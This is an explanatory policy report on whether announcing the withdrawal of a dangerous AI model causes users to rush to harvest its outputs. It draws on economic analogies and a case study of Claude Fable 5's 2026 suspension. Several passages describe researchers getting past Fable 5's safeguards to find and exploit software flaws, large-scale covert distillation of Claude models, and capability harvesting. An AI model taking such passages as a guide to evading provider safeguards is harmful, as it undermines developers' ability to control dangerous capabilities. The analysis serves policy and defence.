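# How Announcing the Withdrawal of a Risky AI Model Changes What Users Do Before It Goes

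## What does withdrawing a risky model involve, and who could act first?

An AI model, such as the language model behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Developers regularly withdraw models, mostly because newer ones have replaced them. Occasionally a developer, or a government with the legal power to require it, wants a model withdrawn because it has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could help someone cause severe harm to others, for example in cyberattacks or biology. Whoever decides to withdraw the model must also decide whether to tell users in advance. A warning gives businesses that depend on the model time to switch to something else, but it also gives time to anyone who wants to get as much out of the model as possible before it goes.

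Withdrawal here means ending or sharply restricting access to a model that people can already use. The notice period is the time between the public announcement and the end of access. There is very little direct data on whether people use a dangerous model more heavily during that time, and the answer depends first on how they access the model.

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Most people use a model that runs on someone else's computers. An app sends the user's text to a data centre, where the model runs, and then shows the answer. Businesses can have their own software send requests to the model through an interface called an API, usually with a key that identifies the paying account. Neither kind of user receives the model itself, so neither can run it once the provider stops answering requests.

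The provider keeps the model's weights to itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download such an open-weight model and run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. Sites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but copies stored elsewhere keep working. In 2024 Microsoft deleted its open-weight model WizardLM 2 within hours of release because its researchers had missed a required toxicity test. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online.

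A company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, update safeguards, revoke access or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company can do none of this with a downloaded copy. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers cannot observe what people do with released weights. Neither they nor researchers could therefore measure a surge in use, even afterwards. The closest equivalent would be a wave of downloads before the files are removed. Most of the evidence on withdrawal therefore concerns hosted models.

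Even a hosted model can be available through several services that shut it off at different times. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, removed GPT-4o and other models from the ChatGPT app in February 2026 but left them running in the API, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. Cloud companies also resell models on their own schedules. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ended its own service for an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, on April 20, 2026, while Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* set the shutdown on Google's platform for August 23, four months later. The delay hardly matters for a weak and outdated model, but access to a dangerous one ends only when the last service shuts it off, so the developer needs its partners to act as well.

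### Retirement, danger and the steps short of a shutdown

Routine retirement follows a published timetable. OpenAI gives each API model one of three states: active models have no announced shutdown date, deprecated models have one but still work, and shut-down models no longer accept requests through the standard API. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes a similar sequence, with an added "legacy" stage for models that no longer receive updates. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice.

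These minimums are of limited use for predicting how much notice users will get if a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's minimums apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* added a promise to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but the November version omits it. Customers should probably assume that they are not guaranteed any notice when a model is withdrawn for safety reasons.

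Models retired routinely also tend to differ from models withdrawn for danger. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and OpenAI has retired groups of models whose usage was already declining. A model withdrawn for danger may be the newest and most capable one on offer, leaving users with no equal to move to. How users behave before ordinary retirements is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave before a withdrawal for danger. Holding a model back before launch is different again, because the public has no access to lose. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

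If newcomers can still sign up after a model's withdrawal is announced, the announcement may attract people who had never used it. An early 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defined a deprecated model as one closed to new customers. The current definition describes such a model as functional but no longer recommended, and does not mention a bar on new customers. Google Cloud limits the outgoing Claude 3 Haiku to existing customers.

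A full shutdown is only the far end of what a provider can do. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort the options for hosted models into five kinds:

- blocking particular users, or allowing only approved ones
- capping how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering outputs
- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down

A provider can combine these measures, for instance by keeping approved users on while everyone else loses access. O'Brien and colleagues favour targeted measures where these suffice, because a shutdown can break the applications that customers have built, which in some industries could lead to deaths. They note that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was withdrawn after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, before many people or businesses could come to depend on them. Companies may hesitate longer to withdraw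 a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products.

Restrictions can have notice periods too. In May 2026 OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a model by training it further. From July 2, an organisation could start new training jobs only if it had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The May notice came almost exactly 60 days before that date, so an inactive customer who wanted to keep the option to train new models had a reason to send a fine-tuned model at least one request.

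A suspension stops access but may be lifted, while a price change keeps the model available to users willing to pay. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended, given a stricter safety filter and moved to paid usage credits within four weeks in June and July 2026.

### Who might react, and what they would keep

Ordinary users pose the least security risk. Before the model is withdrawn, they can finish a project, save old conversations or simply keep using a model they like. The text and code they save will outlast the model, but hardly any of it is dangerous.

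Businesses that depend on the model need time to replace it more than they need its output. Make, which customers use to build automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. To keep their products working, these customers have to choose a replacement, test it and switch. Some will find this easier because they already use several models, as Fradkin (2025) found for four popular coding and chat apps in *Demand for LLMs*.

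AI agents can help security defenders patch software early by finding previously unknown flaws, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such tools may also help attackers. A defender who hears that a model with this ability will soon be withdrawn has good reason to scan as much code as possible first, because the repairs will remain useful after the model is gone if the software's users install them. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI gave customers of one specialised security model, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, 88 days' notice of its shutdown, though it listed this as a routine retirement with a replacement.

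Rival developers can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. They targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, neither of which Anthropic had scheduled for withdrawal. The attribution comes from a competitor of Alibaba, but if Anthropic's figures are right, large-scale copying can start without a withdrawal deadline. Rivals keep the saved exchanges, and any model they train on them, after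 access ends.

Malicious users may want only what the model produces, rather than a copy of the model. Capability harvesting is the broader term for using a model to produce things that stay useful after access ends, such as training data, designs or lists of software flaws. A list of flaws becomes less useful as defenders fix them, so it matters who gets to a given flaw first, while a harmful biological design might stay useful for years. Malicious users can also look like legitimate customers. Anthropic describes criminals who used a key stolen from a legitimate customer for roughly three weeks.

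### What counts as a rush

A rush is the amount by which use during the notice period exceeds what it would have been on the same days without the announcement. Nobody can observe this counterfactual use, so an analyst has to estimate it. Comparing traffic before and after the announcement can give a badly wrong estimate.

A hypothetical model handles 100 million requests a day. Its developer announces a withdrawal, and daily requests average 130 million over the notice period. The model is still new and gaining users, a successor came out in the same week as the announcement, and the developer had already planned a price cut.

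| | Requests per day (millions) |
|---|---|
| Average before the announcement | 100 |
| Growth expected from recent launch | +12 |
| Tests against the successor that customers would have run anyway | +5 |
| Extra use from the planned price cut | +8 |
| Expected without the announcement | 125 |
| Observed during the notice period | 130 |
| Rush | 5 |

Traffic rose by 30 million, but the rush accounts for only 5 million of that. Some of the rush may also be harmless, because OpenAI advises customers facing a retirement to run representative requests on both the old model and its replacement. Tests prompted by the notice count towards the rush under the definition, although they endanger no one.

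All three adjustments correspond to patterns in real usage. Fradkin used daily figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, and found that use of new models jumped at launch and settled within a few weeks. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from around 50 billion tokens (small chunks of text) a day to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. At a steady rate, that is about 28% growth a fortnight, so a typical model could gain nearly all of the example's 30% without an announcement. On price, the OpenRouter study *State of AI* (2026) describes hobbyists and some developers as very sensitive to cost, and reports some evidence that making models very cheap led people to use them for far more tasks.

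Harvesting traffic fluctuates even without a withdrawal announcement. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. The Alibaba-linked campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day but averaged about 1.6 million a day over three months. If one harvester's traffic nearly doubled after an announcement, it could therefore be a coincidence.

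It is also possible to miss a real rush. If customers were already leaving and the invented model's traffic would otherwise have fallen to 80 million requests a day, steady traffic of 100 million would include a rush of 20 million that a simple chart would not show. And because the total combines all users, a few harvesters could double their use while departing businesses lower the total.

Apart from any rush it causes, giving notice creates extra exposure, which is the ordinary risky use that continues only because the provider did not cut access at once. Suppose that 2,000 dangerous requests a day get past the safeguards. Two weeks' notice allows 28,000 of them even if nobody changes their behaviour. If the announcement sets off a rush that raises dangerous use by half, that adds 14,000. Dangerous use would have to more than double before the rush became the larger problem, assuming all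 requests are equally harmful, which they may well not be.

To measure a rush directly, an analyst would want daily usage counts for the model from several weeks before the announcement until the cut-off, the same counts for a similar model that was staying, and a breakdown by type of account and task. Providers hold such records, but an Anthropic customer can export only its own usage by model. OpenRouter publishes daily totals by model, but these leave out use through apps such as ChatGPT and lean towards programming and role-play. Fradkin also warns that comparisons over time assume no other event of similar importance happened in the same period. That assumption would be hard to defend if a safety scare filled the news. No provider appears to have published daily usage figures from the days before a model was withdrawn for safety reasons.

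## Why might an announcement raise use, and why might it lower it?

There are no daily usage figures from a safety withdrawal, so a forecast of the rush has to start from what users stand to gain. Someone who learns that a model will soon disappear can do some of next month's work now. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the results stay useful, how good the alternatives will be and how much the extra work costs.

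### When stocking up pays

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine. It leaves out emotion and users who hurry only because they expect others to, as depositors do in a bank run.

Suppose a user will need an output after access ends, such as an answer for a customer, a piece of code or an example for training another model. The output will then be worth v, and the best substitute available will be worth a, after subtracting the cost of using it. The user could make the output now and store it, but some stored outputs will be useless by the time they are needed, and the user will then need the substitute. Let s be the share of the stored value that survives.

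A user with nothing stored gets a. A user who has stored the output gets v with probability s and a otherwise, which averages sv + (1 − s)a. Storing therefore adds s(v − a). Because the benefit comes later, a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, scales it down:

gain from one stored output = d × s × (v − a)

The user keeps making extra outputs until the gain from another no longer outweighs the provider's price and the staff time required. Someone breaking the provider's rules also has to weigh the risk of detection.

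| | Business | Harvester |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the output (v) | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the best substitute (a) | 9 | 3 |
| Share that survives storage (s) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Discount factor (d) | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from storing one output | 0.2 | 6.3 |

The business in the table runs a customer-service tool. It cannot predict what customers will ask next month, so few stored answers would be useful, and a successor model does the job almost as well. The harvester is collecting training data, nearly all of which will stay useful after the model is withdrawn, and the other models it can access are much worse for this purpose.

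To turn these gains into quantities, suppose the first extra output costs 0.01 and each further one costs 0.01 more, because rate limits force the user to open new accounts or find other workarounds. The business stops after 20 extra outputs and the harvester after 630. If the provider then adds a flat charge of 0.50 per output, the business makes none, while the harvester still makes 580. A modest price rise could therefore stop ordinary customers from stocking up but hardly slow the people who cause the most concern.

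The harvester's result depends heavily on the substitute. If a rival offers a model with nearly the same ability, so that *a* rises from 3 to 9, the harvester's gain falls from 6.3 to 0.9. When a safety withdrawal removes the most capable model on the market, *a* is low. If several developers withdraw similar models at once, *a* falls further.

Users also have to believe the announcement. A harvester who sees only an even chance that the provider will go through with the withdrawal expects half the gain, or 3.15. If a rumour leads people to stock up before the official notice, an analyst who treats the weeks before the notice as normal will underestimate how much the withdrawal raised use.

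### Extra exposure and the rush

Giving notice adds risk even without stockpiling, because ordinary risky use continues until the cut-off. At 100 risky uses a day, 14 days' notice allows 1,400 more uses than immediate withdrawal would, and a 30% rise in use from stockpiling adds another 420.

The harm from the rush and the harm from the delay both grow in proportion to the daily number of risky uses and the length of the notice, so these two factors don't affect which harm is larger. That depends on how much risky use rises and how much harm each rush use does. Let r be the proportional rise in risky use, and let h be the harm from one rush use divided by the harm from one ordinary risky use. The rush does more harm than the delay when r × h is greater than 1. If risky use rises by 30%, each rush use has to do more than about 3.3 times the usual harm for the rush to be worse.

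| Rise in risky use (r) | Relative harm of a rush use (h) | Harm from delay | Harm from the rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1,400 | 420 |
| 30% | 5 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| 120% | 1 | 1,400 | 1,680 |

*Harm in units of one ordinary risky use, over 14 days.*

Harvested outputs could plausibly pass this threshold because they remain usable after the cut-off. An ordinary risky request might help with one attempted attack, while a saved dataset could help train a model that answers thousands of such requests. A single unusually harmful output, such as a workable design for a weapon, could also outweigh everything else. But some malicious users would have moved to another model if the provider had cut access at once. For these users, the counts overstate the harm from both the delay and the rush.

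Extra exposure grows with every day of delay, but the rush may stop growing once harvesters have all they want. The harvester in the first example stops at 630 extra outputs whether the notice lasts two weeks or four. But if a daily limit restricts how much the harvester can collect, doubling the notice doubles the stockpile.

### Reasons to leave early

The same announcement gives many users reasons to use the model less. A failed switch to a replacement could take a business's product offline, so cautious businesses will switch early and stop sending their daily traffic to the old model. Their tests add some requests to the old model, but probably fewer than switching removes.

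Developers choosing a model for a new product have little reason to pick one that is about to be withdrawn. Bruno and Hagerty (2025), in *Anticipatory Effects of Regulating the Commons*, describe a similar effect in their theory of groundwater use. A farmer who expects limits on pumping may pump more beforehand. But the limits also reduce the return on orchards and new wells, which pay off only over many years, and a farmer who plants fewer trees needs less water well before the limits begin. Total use before the limits can therefore rise or fall. A product built on an AI model likewise commits its developer to a long series of requests. Over a notice period of a few weeks, though, the loss of new products would mostly slow the growth of traffic rather than reduce existing traffic.

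Loss of trust could reduce use faster. A customer who sees a provider withdraw one model may worry about its other models and take all its business to a competitor. Fear of scrutiny could also deter some malicious users, since a provider that calls its model dangerous is probably searching its records for misuse. This fear would most deter people whose accounts carry their real names. A criminal using a stolen key has less to lose and might instead rush to use the model before it goes.

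### What the green paradox predicts

Climate policy has a related problem. In *Public Policies against Global Warming*, the economist Hans-Werner Sinn (2008) argued that suppliers who expect greener policies to lower their future prices will extract fossil fuels faster. An owner can leave a barrel of oil in the ground or sell it and invest the money. If the owner expects a future law to reduce demand, the barrel in the ground loses value, so the owner has more reason to sell now. When many owners do this, the extra supply pushes down today's price, and consumers burn more. Sinn calls this the green paradox.

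In *The Green Paradox* (2015), Sinn argues that a climate policy's effect on when fossil fuel owners sell depends on how quickly the policy lowers the price they receive. If the loss in price grows faster than the return on other investments, owners sell sooner. If it grows at the same rate, they keep their plans, and if it grows more slowly, they wait. An announced withdrawal resembles the first case, because users lose nothing during the notice period and then lose access entirely.

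Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, use a simple model with a fixed stock of oil that costs nothing to extract. The price rises at the rate of interest, and owners eventually sell everything. If interest is 3% and a 1% price rise reduces demand by 0.59%, consumers initially use about 1.8% of the stock a year, and their use slowly declines. A cap on consumption from 2050 blocks some later sales, so owners sell that oil before 2050 instead.

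Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested the theory on the US Acid Rain Program. A law signed in November 1990 required the oldest and dirtiest coal-fired power plants to have an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted from January 1995. The paper tested three predictions about the four years in between: coal should become cheaper, the plants should burn more of it, and they should shift towards high-sulphur coal, which mines would later find hardest to sell.

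They used monthly coal delivery records from 1986 to 1994. To find out whether plants burned more coal, they compared those facing the 1995 deadline with other plants in the same states. Existing federal rules already limited emissions at many of the comparison plants, which left them less room to react. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, so the comparison plants give a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without it.

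The price of coal on the spot market, where plants buy without a long-term contract, averaged 9% less in 1990–1992 than in 1987–1989, and the discount on high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. However, the plants facing the deadline did not buy detectably more coal than the comparison group, except for those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market. These plants increased their purchases by roughly 14–17% relative to other plants facing the deadline. The third prediction failed, because plants began buying cleaner coal on the spot market as early as 1991.

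The quantity results are more convincing than the fall in price. Di Maria and colleagues had no comparison group for prices, and their estimates show a swing of about 17 cents per unit of heat between 1987 and 1988, before the government had proposed the programme, which is larger than the later fall of 14 cents.

Di Maria and colleagues suggest several reasons why so few plants burned more coal. Many had long-term contracts and already ran close to full capacity, and four years was too short to justify expanding an old plant. Scrutiny may also have mattered, since plants moved further towards cleaner coal in states where regulators had to approve their compliance plans in advance. An AI customer, by contrast, can often multiply its requests within minutes, up to its rate limit, without building anything. Harvesters therefore resemble the flexible spot-market buyers, while businesses preparing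 for a switch are more like the plants that changed fuel early.

Studies of climate law give the theory more support. Norman and Schlenker followed a prediction market on whether the Waxman-Markey climate bill would pass in 2009 or 2010. On days when passage became more likely, oil futures fell, including contracts for delivery two years later. The effect was larger on days when the odds changed a lot. Those changes mostly followed committee meetings scheduled in advance, so falling oil prices are unlikely to have caused them. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passage would have raised current world oil consumption by 2%. The bill never became law, so nobody could check that estimate against actual consumption.

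Lemoine (2017, *Green Expectations*) found that coal futures rose in price when the US Senate's climate effort collapsed in April 2010. He estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions before the collapse, and he attributes the market's response to coal storage. Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill unfolded in the same week, which makes this single event hard to interpret.

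The theory in all three studies concerns owners who cut prices to sell a limited stock sooner. A hosted AI model has no such stock, since answering a request today doesn't reduce its ability to answer one tomorrow, and a provider that considers its model dangerous has no reason to promote it with lower prices. The closer parallel is with users, who can act now or lose the chance.

Fishing boats faced that choice when Kiribati, a Pacific island nation, decided to close the Phoenix Islands Protected Area to commercial fishing on January 1, 2015. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite data to estimate daily fishing there and around two other Kiribati island groups, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away. Fishing followed nearly identical trends in both places until September 2013, when Google searches first showed signs of a possible full closure. Fishing in the area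 due to close then rose by 130% relative to the comparison waters. The extra fishing equalled the amount the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

Analysts would need this kind of comparison to measure a rush before an AI withdrawal. Fishing more than doubled, so if every hour of fishing did equal harm, the rush did more damage than the ordinary fishing that continued because of the delay. Fleets tended to increase their fishing in proportion to how much they already fished in the area. McDermott and colleagues could not observe what boat captains expected, but anticipation is the most likely explanation because trends were similar before the news and diverged sharply afterwards. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since boats had been leaving some fish to catch later, whereas AI users mostly wait because they do not yet know what they will need.

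A 2014 California law requires local agencies to stop the depletion of groundwater by 2040 or 2042, but Bruno and Hagerty found no sign that groundwater users reacted. They compared cropland on either side of boundaries between areas that face stricter and looser limits. Orchard and vineyard planting, well drilling and estimated water use followed similar patterns on both sides. Extra pumping and early saving could not simply have cancelled out, since investment did not change either. The remaining explanations are that farmers doubt the limits will be strict or that the deadline is too distant to matter.

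The deadline's distance could easily explain why California's farmers ignored it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a gain 26 years away is worth 8% of its face value today, while a gain 60 days away is worth 98%. AI notice periods run from weeks to months, so the farmers' behavior is poor evidence that AI users would ignore a deadline.

### Reactance and scarcity

People may also want something more, or resent its replacement more, simply because someone is taking it away. Psychologists call this reactance, the drive to restore a freedom that a person has lost or expects to lose. In the stocking-up formula, reactance widens the gap between v and a. If irritation lowers the business's rating of its substitute from 9 to 7, the business's gain from storing an output triples to 0.6, which is still less than a tenth of the harvester's.

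Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, studied a ban on phosphate detergents in Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami. From January 1, 1972, the county prohibited their sale, possession and use. Seven to nine weeks later, interviewers questioned 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where people could still buy the detergents. All had mainly used phosphate brands in the previous six months. On average, the Miami women rated phosphate detergents higher than the Tampa women did on all seven qualities surveyed. For stain removal, the average ratings were 8.00 in Miami and 6.96 in Tampa on an 11-point scale.

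The Miami women might have noticed that the new products cleaned less well, so Mazis put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer quickly began selling phosphate-free versions of all its brands under their old names, so 23 of the women could stay with a familiar brand, while 44 had to switch. The women who had to switch rated phosphate-free detergents lower than the others did, for example 6.14 against 7.41 for stain removal. The two groups gave the old phosphate detergents similar ratings. The loss of choice seems mainly to have made people dislike the replacement.

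Mazis found no significant differences between phosphate-free brands, but he studied so few women that he could have missed differences in quality. He also measured attitudes after the ban rather than purchases before it. He mentions residents who hoarded phosphate detergent or smuggled it in from nearby counties but does not count them, so the study doesn't show the size of any rush to buy before the ban.

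Later phosphate bans raise the same possibilities. Chicago Booth's *Why Phosphate Bans Aren't Likely to Improve Water Quality* reports the researcher Keiser's warning that people may buy banned detergent in the next county and stock up on lawn fertiliser around seasonal limits. Similarly, an AI user could switch to another cloud platform that still offers the same model.

Resentment may be strongest during the notice period. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies* reports, based on survey data (N = 49,674) and six experiments (N = 4,629), that people react more negatively to policies such as carbon taxes and vaccine mandates before they start than afterwards. Beforehand, people focus more on what they personally stand to lose. Explaining the benefits to society reduced the initial resistance. An AI provider could similarly explain why its model is dangerous, but giving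 details would also show malicious users what to try before the deadline.

Scarcity can raise demand even among people who don't resent the withdrawal. People often treat limited availability as a sign of quality, and a model that its developer considers too dangerous to offer sounds unusually capable. The announcement could therefore attract curious new users if the provider still accepts them. Unlike established users, they would have no projects to move elsewhere, so all their requests would add to the increase in use before the withdrawal.

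### Predictions to test

These arguments lead to different expectations for different withdrawals:

- Before a routine retirement with a good successor, total use should stay flat or fall. A large surge in ordinary business traffic would count against the stocking-up formula.
- When users have no close substitute, the largest increases should come from accounts that save outputs in bulk. This could happen even while total traffic falls.
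- If the fishing case is a good guide, existing heavy users should account for most of the rush. If scarcity matters more, newcomers should account for a large share wherever registration stays open.
- Users whose outputs quickly go out of date should wait until the last few days. Harvesters who are up against a daily limit should start at once, and businesses should move away gradually throughout the notice period.
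- People attached to a particular model should complain about its replacement, even when it performs well on tests. Their complaints could be much more noticeable than any change in their use.
- Buyers of physical goods should stock up most on things that keep for years and have no good substitute, such as certain guns before a ban or advanced chips before an export cut-off. If they stock up just as heavily on goods that spoil or that they can easily replace, fear or imitation probably explains more than the formula does.

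## What did users do when Claude Fable 5 was cut off, and before its later deadlines?

Within six weeks, Claude Fable 5 went through a sudden cut-off and then a series of announced deadlines, so it offers an early check on these predictions. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and switched it off three days later because of a US government order. Users had almost no time to prepare, so they mostly kept only what they had already saved during ordinary use. After the model returned on July 1, Anthropic repeatedly announced and then postponed the date on which subscribers would have to pay extra for it. These deadlines gave users time to react, but users stood to lose only a low price.

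### The shutdown on June 12

Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, are versions of the same underlying system. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and block them. At launch these covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, among other subjects, according to *Behold Mythos!*

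At 5:21pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since a customer's address or payment card doesn't show citizenship. The order took effect immediately, so the company disabled both models for everyone. This was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

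The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. By Anthropic's account, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, an attacker could have done this with another model and had little reason to hurry. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and it tested only the reported findings, not everything someone might have got out of Fable 5.

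The cut-off took several hours. Anthropic had published its statement by 9:01pm, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Fable 5 still worked for him. He then ran a script that sent the model "hi" about once a minute. He got the last reply just before 9:58pm and the first error at 9:59pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces an official status notice timed at 12:50am on June 13, which would be 8:50pm Eastern if the time is in UTC. So anyone who saw the news straight away had about an hour when the model might still answer.

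That accidental notice period could have mattered to someone with automated tools, since the Alibaba-linked distillation campaign averaged about 67,000 exchanges an hour. No traffic figures have been published for that evening, and one person's log isn't enough to tell whether other accounts lost access sooner. Anthropic may be able to find out, because it had required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days to investigate ways around the safeguards. Those records can help Anthropic identify misuse, but it can't use them to take back anything a user has saved.

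The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, the government had already approved a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, which may have been simpler to arrange because Anthropic already knew who they were.

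### What people kept from the first three days

Some customers had used Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which the model reads files, runs commands and edits programs over many steps. Claude Code saves a log of these steps on the user's computer. The shutdown did not affect those logs, and other people can use them as training data.

A group called Glint Research published one such collection. ThakiCloud's *Fable-5-traces* describes it as 4,665 training examples from 60 sessions, covering the model's reasoning, tool use and written answers. The maker of an adapted copy removed six duplicates, leaving 4,659 examples. The description of that copy dates the suspension to June 22, ten days after it happened, perhaps because June 22 was the last day that subscriptions were due to include Fable 5.

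The logs seem to come from ordinary work, much of it by one developer. In one session, the user wants a multiplayer shooting game modelled on Counter-Strike. About 81% of the examples end with the model using a tool, for example to list a project's files. The maker of the adapted copy also had to delete two working access keys for another company's AI service, which appeared 204 times in total. A developer who had planned to publish the sessions would probably have kept the keys out.

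Nobody needed advance notice to collect this material. Glint Research gathers saved sessions from Fable 5 and five other Claude models through *Trace Intake*, an undated upload page. The classifiers that look for distillation were also unlikely to prevent this, since the developer was asking for a game and not for training data.

The collection is tiny compared with commercial copying. The adapted copy contains about 12 million tokens. Even if Fable 5 had written all of them, they would have cost about $600 at Anthropic's output price, excluding input. The Alibaba-linked campaign averaged a similar number of exchanges about every four minutes. With two weeks' notice, Glint Research could have asked volunteers to run Fable 5 purely to produce examples, and might have collected far more.

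Public datasets also contain little information about the most worrying users, because someone who spent those three days searching software for exploitable flaws would have good reason to keep the results private.

### Whether the copies gained any ability

Hobbyists used the logs to train small open-weight models further. One called the result Qwable, apparently combining Fable with Qwen, the Chinese model family it is built on. In the description of the training data, the maker calls Fable 5 "briefly available" and gives no date for its return, so the description was probably written before July 1. If so, Qwable was made during the suspension, when the public could not get new Fable 5 outputs.

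It is much less clear that Qwable learned anything useful. Its maker trained it for 582 steps on a single graphics processor and reported a final loss of about 0.80. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the text of the examples, not whether the model can solve new problems. The starting model had already learned from the outputs of Claude Opus 4.7, so any improvement would be hard to credit to Fable 5.

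Fable 5 may not have written all the text in Glint Research's collection. Two other collections of Fable 5 sessions contain no readable reasoning, because Anthropic's service withheld it. Glint Research reportedly added the reasoning in its collection, and it is unclear where that text came from. If another model wrote it afterwards, anyone training on it was partly copying that model.

Other hobbyists have acknowledged the limits of their models. In *Parable Qwen3 8B Claude Fable 5*, a developer who trained a smaller model on the same logs and a second dataset recommends the original Qwen model to anyone who needs the most accurate tool use. The developer says the new version adds a "reasoning voice". On 2 of 34 test prompts, it replied with a tool command when the user needed ordinary prose.

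Another developer trained a Qwen model for about three minutes on ten logs, five from Fable 5 and five from the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 Coder. The developer gave the model a polished description and a version number, then explained that the release was meant to show how easily a famous name can lead people to trust an untested model. The developer advised people to ignore the name and ask for proper evaluations.

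A proper evaluation would test the original Qwen model and the retrained one on the same unfamiliar tasks. Without that comparison, there is no good evidence that training on a few thousand logs transferred Fable 5's coding skill, let alone a dangerous capability. A company with millions of exchanges might transfer much more of its ability. If any of the hobbyists' open-weight models turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic could not switch them off.

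### Four end dates for cheap access

At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its paid plans only until June 22. From June 23, subscribers would need usage credits, which charge for each request, although Anthropic planned to return the model to subscriptions once it had enough computing capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The suspension came before the switch to credits.

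When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it at no extra cost. Beyond that, they paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

| Last day of included use | Announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 22 | June 9 | The suspension ended access first |
| July 7 | June 30 | Anthropic extended it hours before the cut-off |
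| July 12 | July 7 | Anthropic extended it on the final day |
| July 19 | July 12 | Cheaper plans lost included use, and more expensive ones kept it |

Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reported the first extension on the evening of July 7. Willison posted news of the next one at 2:20pm Pacific time on July 12, more than nine hours before the cut-off. The Free Press Journal (2026) put it in the early hours of July 13, after the cut-off had passed, possibly because the newspaper is Indian and it was already July 13 in India.

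From July 20, Anthropic permanently included Fable 5 in the Max and Team Premium plans. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans had to use credits for it, and got a one-time credit of $100, enough for 2 million output tokens if they spent nothing on input. Max subscribers also lost a temporary 50% increase in usage limits at the same time, a cut of one third according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* now lists the same division between plans for the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

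Under the stocking-up formula, subscribers who stored an output before the deadline saved at most the price of making it later, because they could still get the same output from Fable 5 by paying for credits. For example, a review of a company's code that takes 2 million tokens of input and 200,000 of output would cost $30 in credits, so doing it early would save at most $30. After a safety withdrawal, nobody could buy credits for the model, so a harvester who missed the deadline could lose far more than $30.

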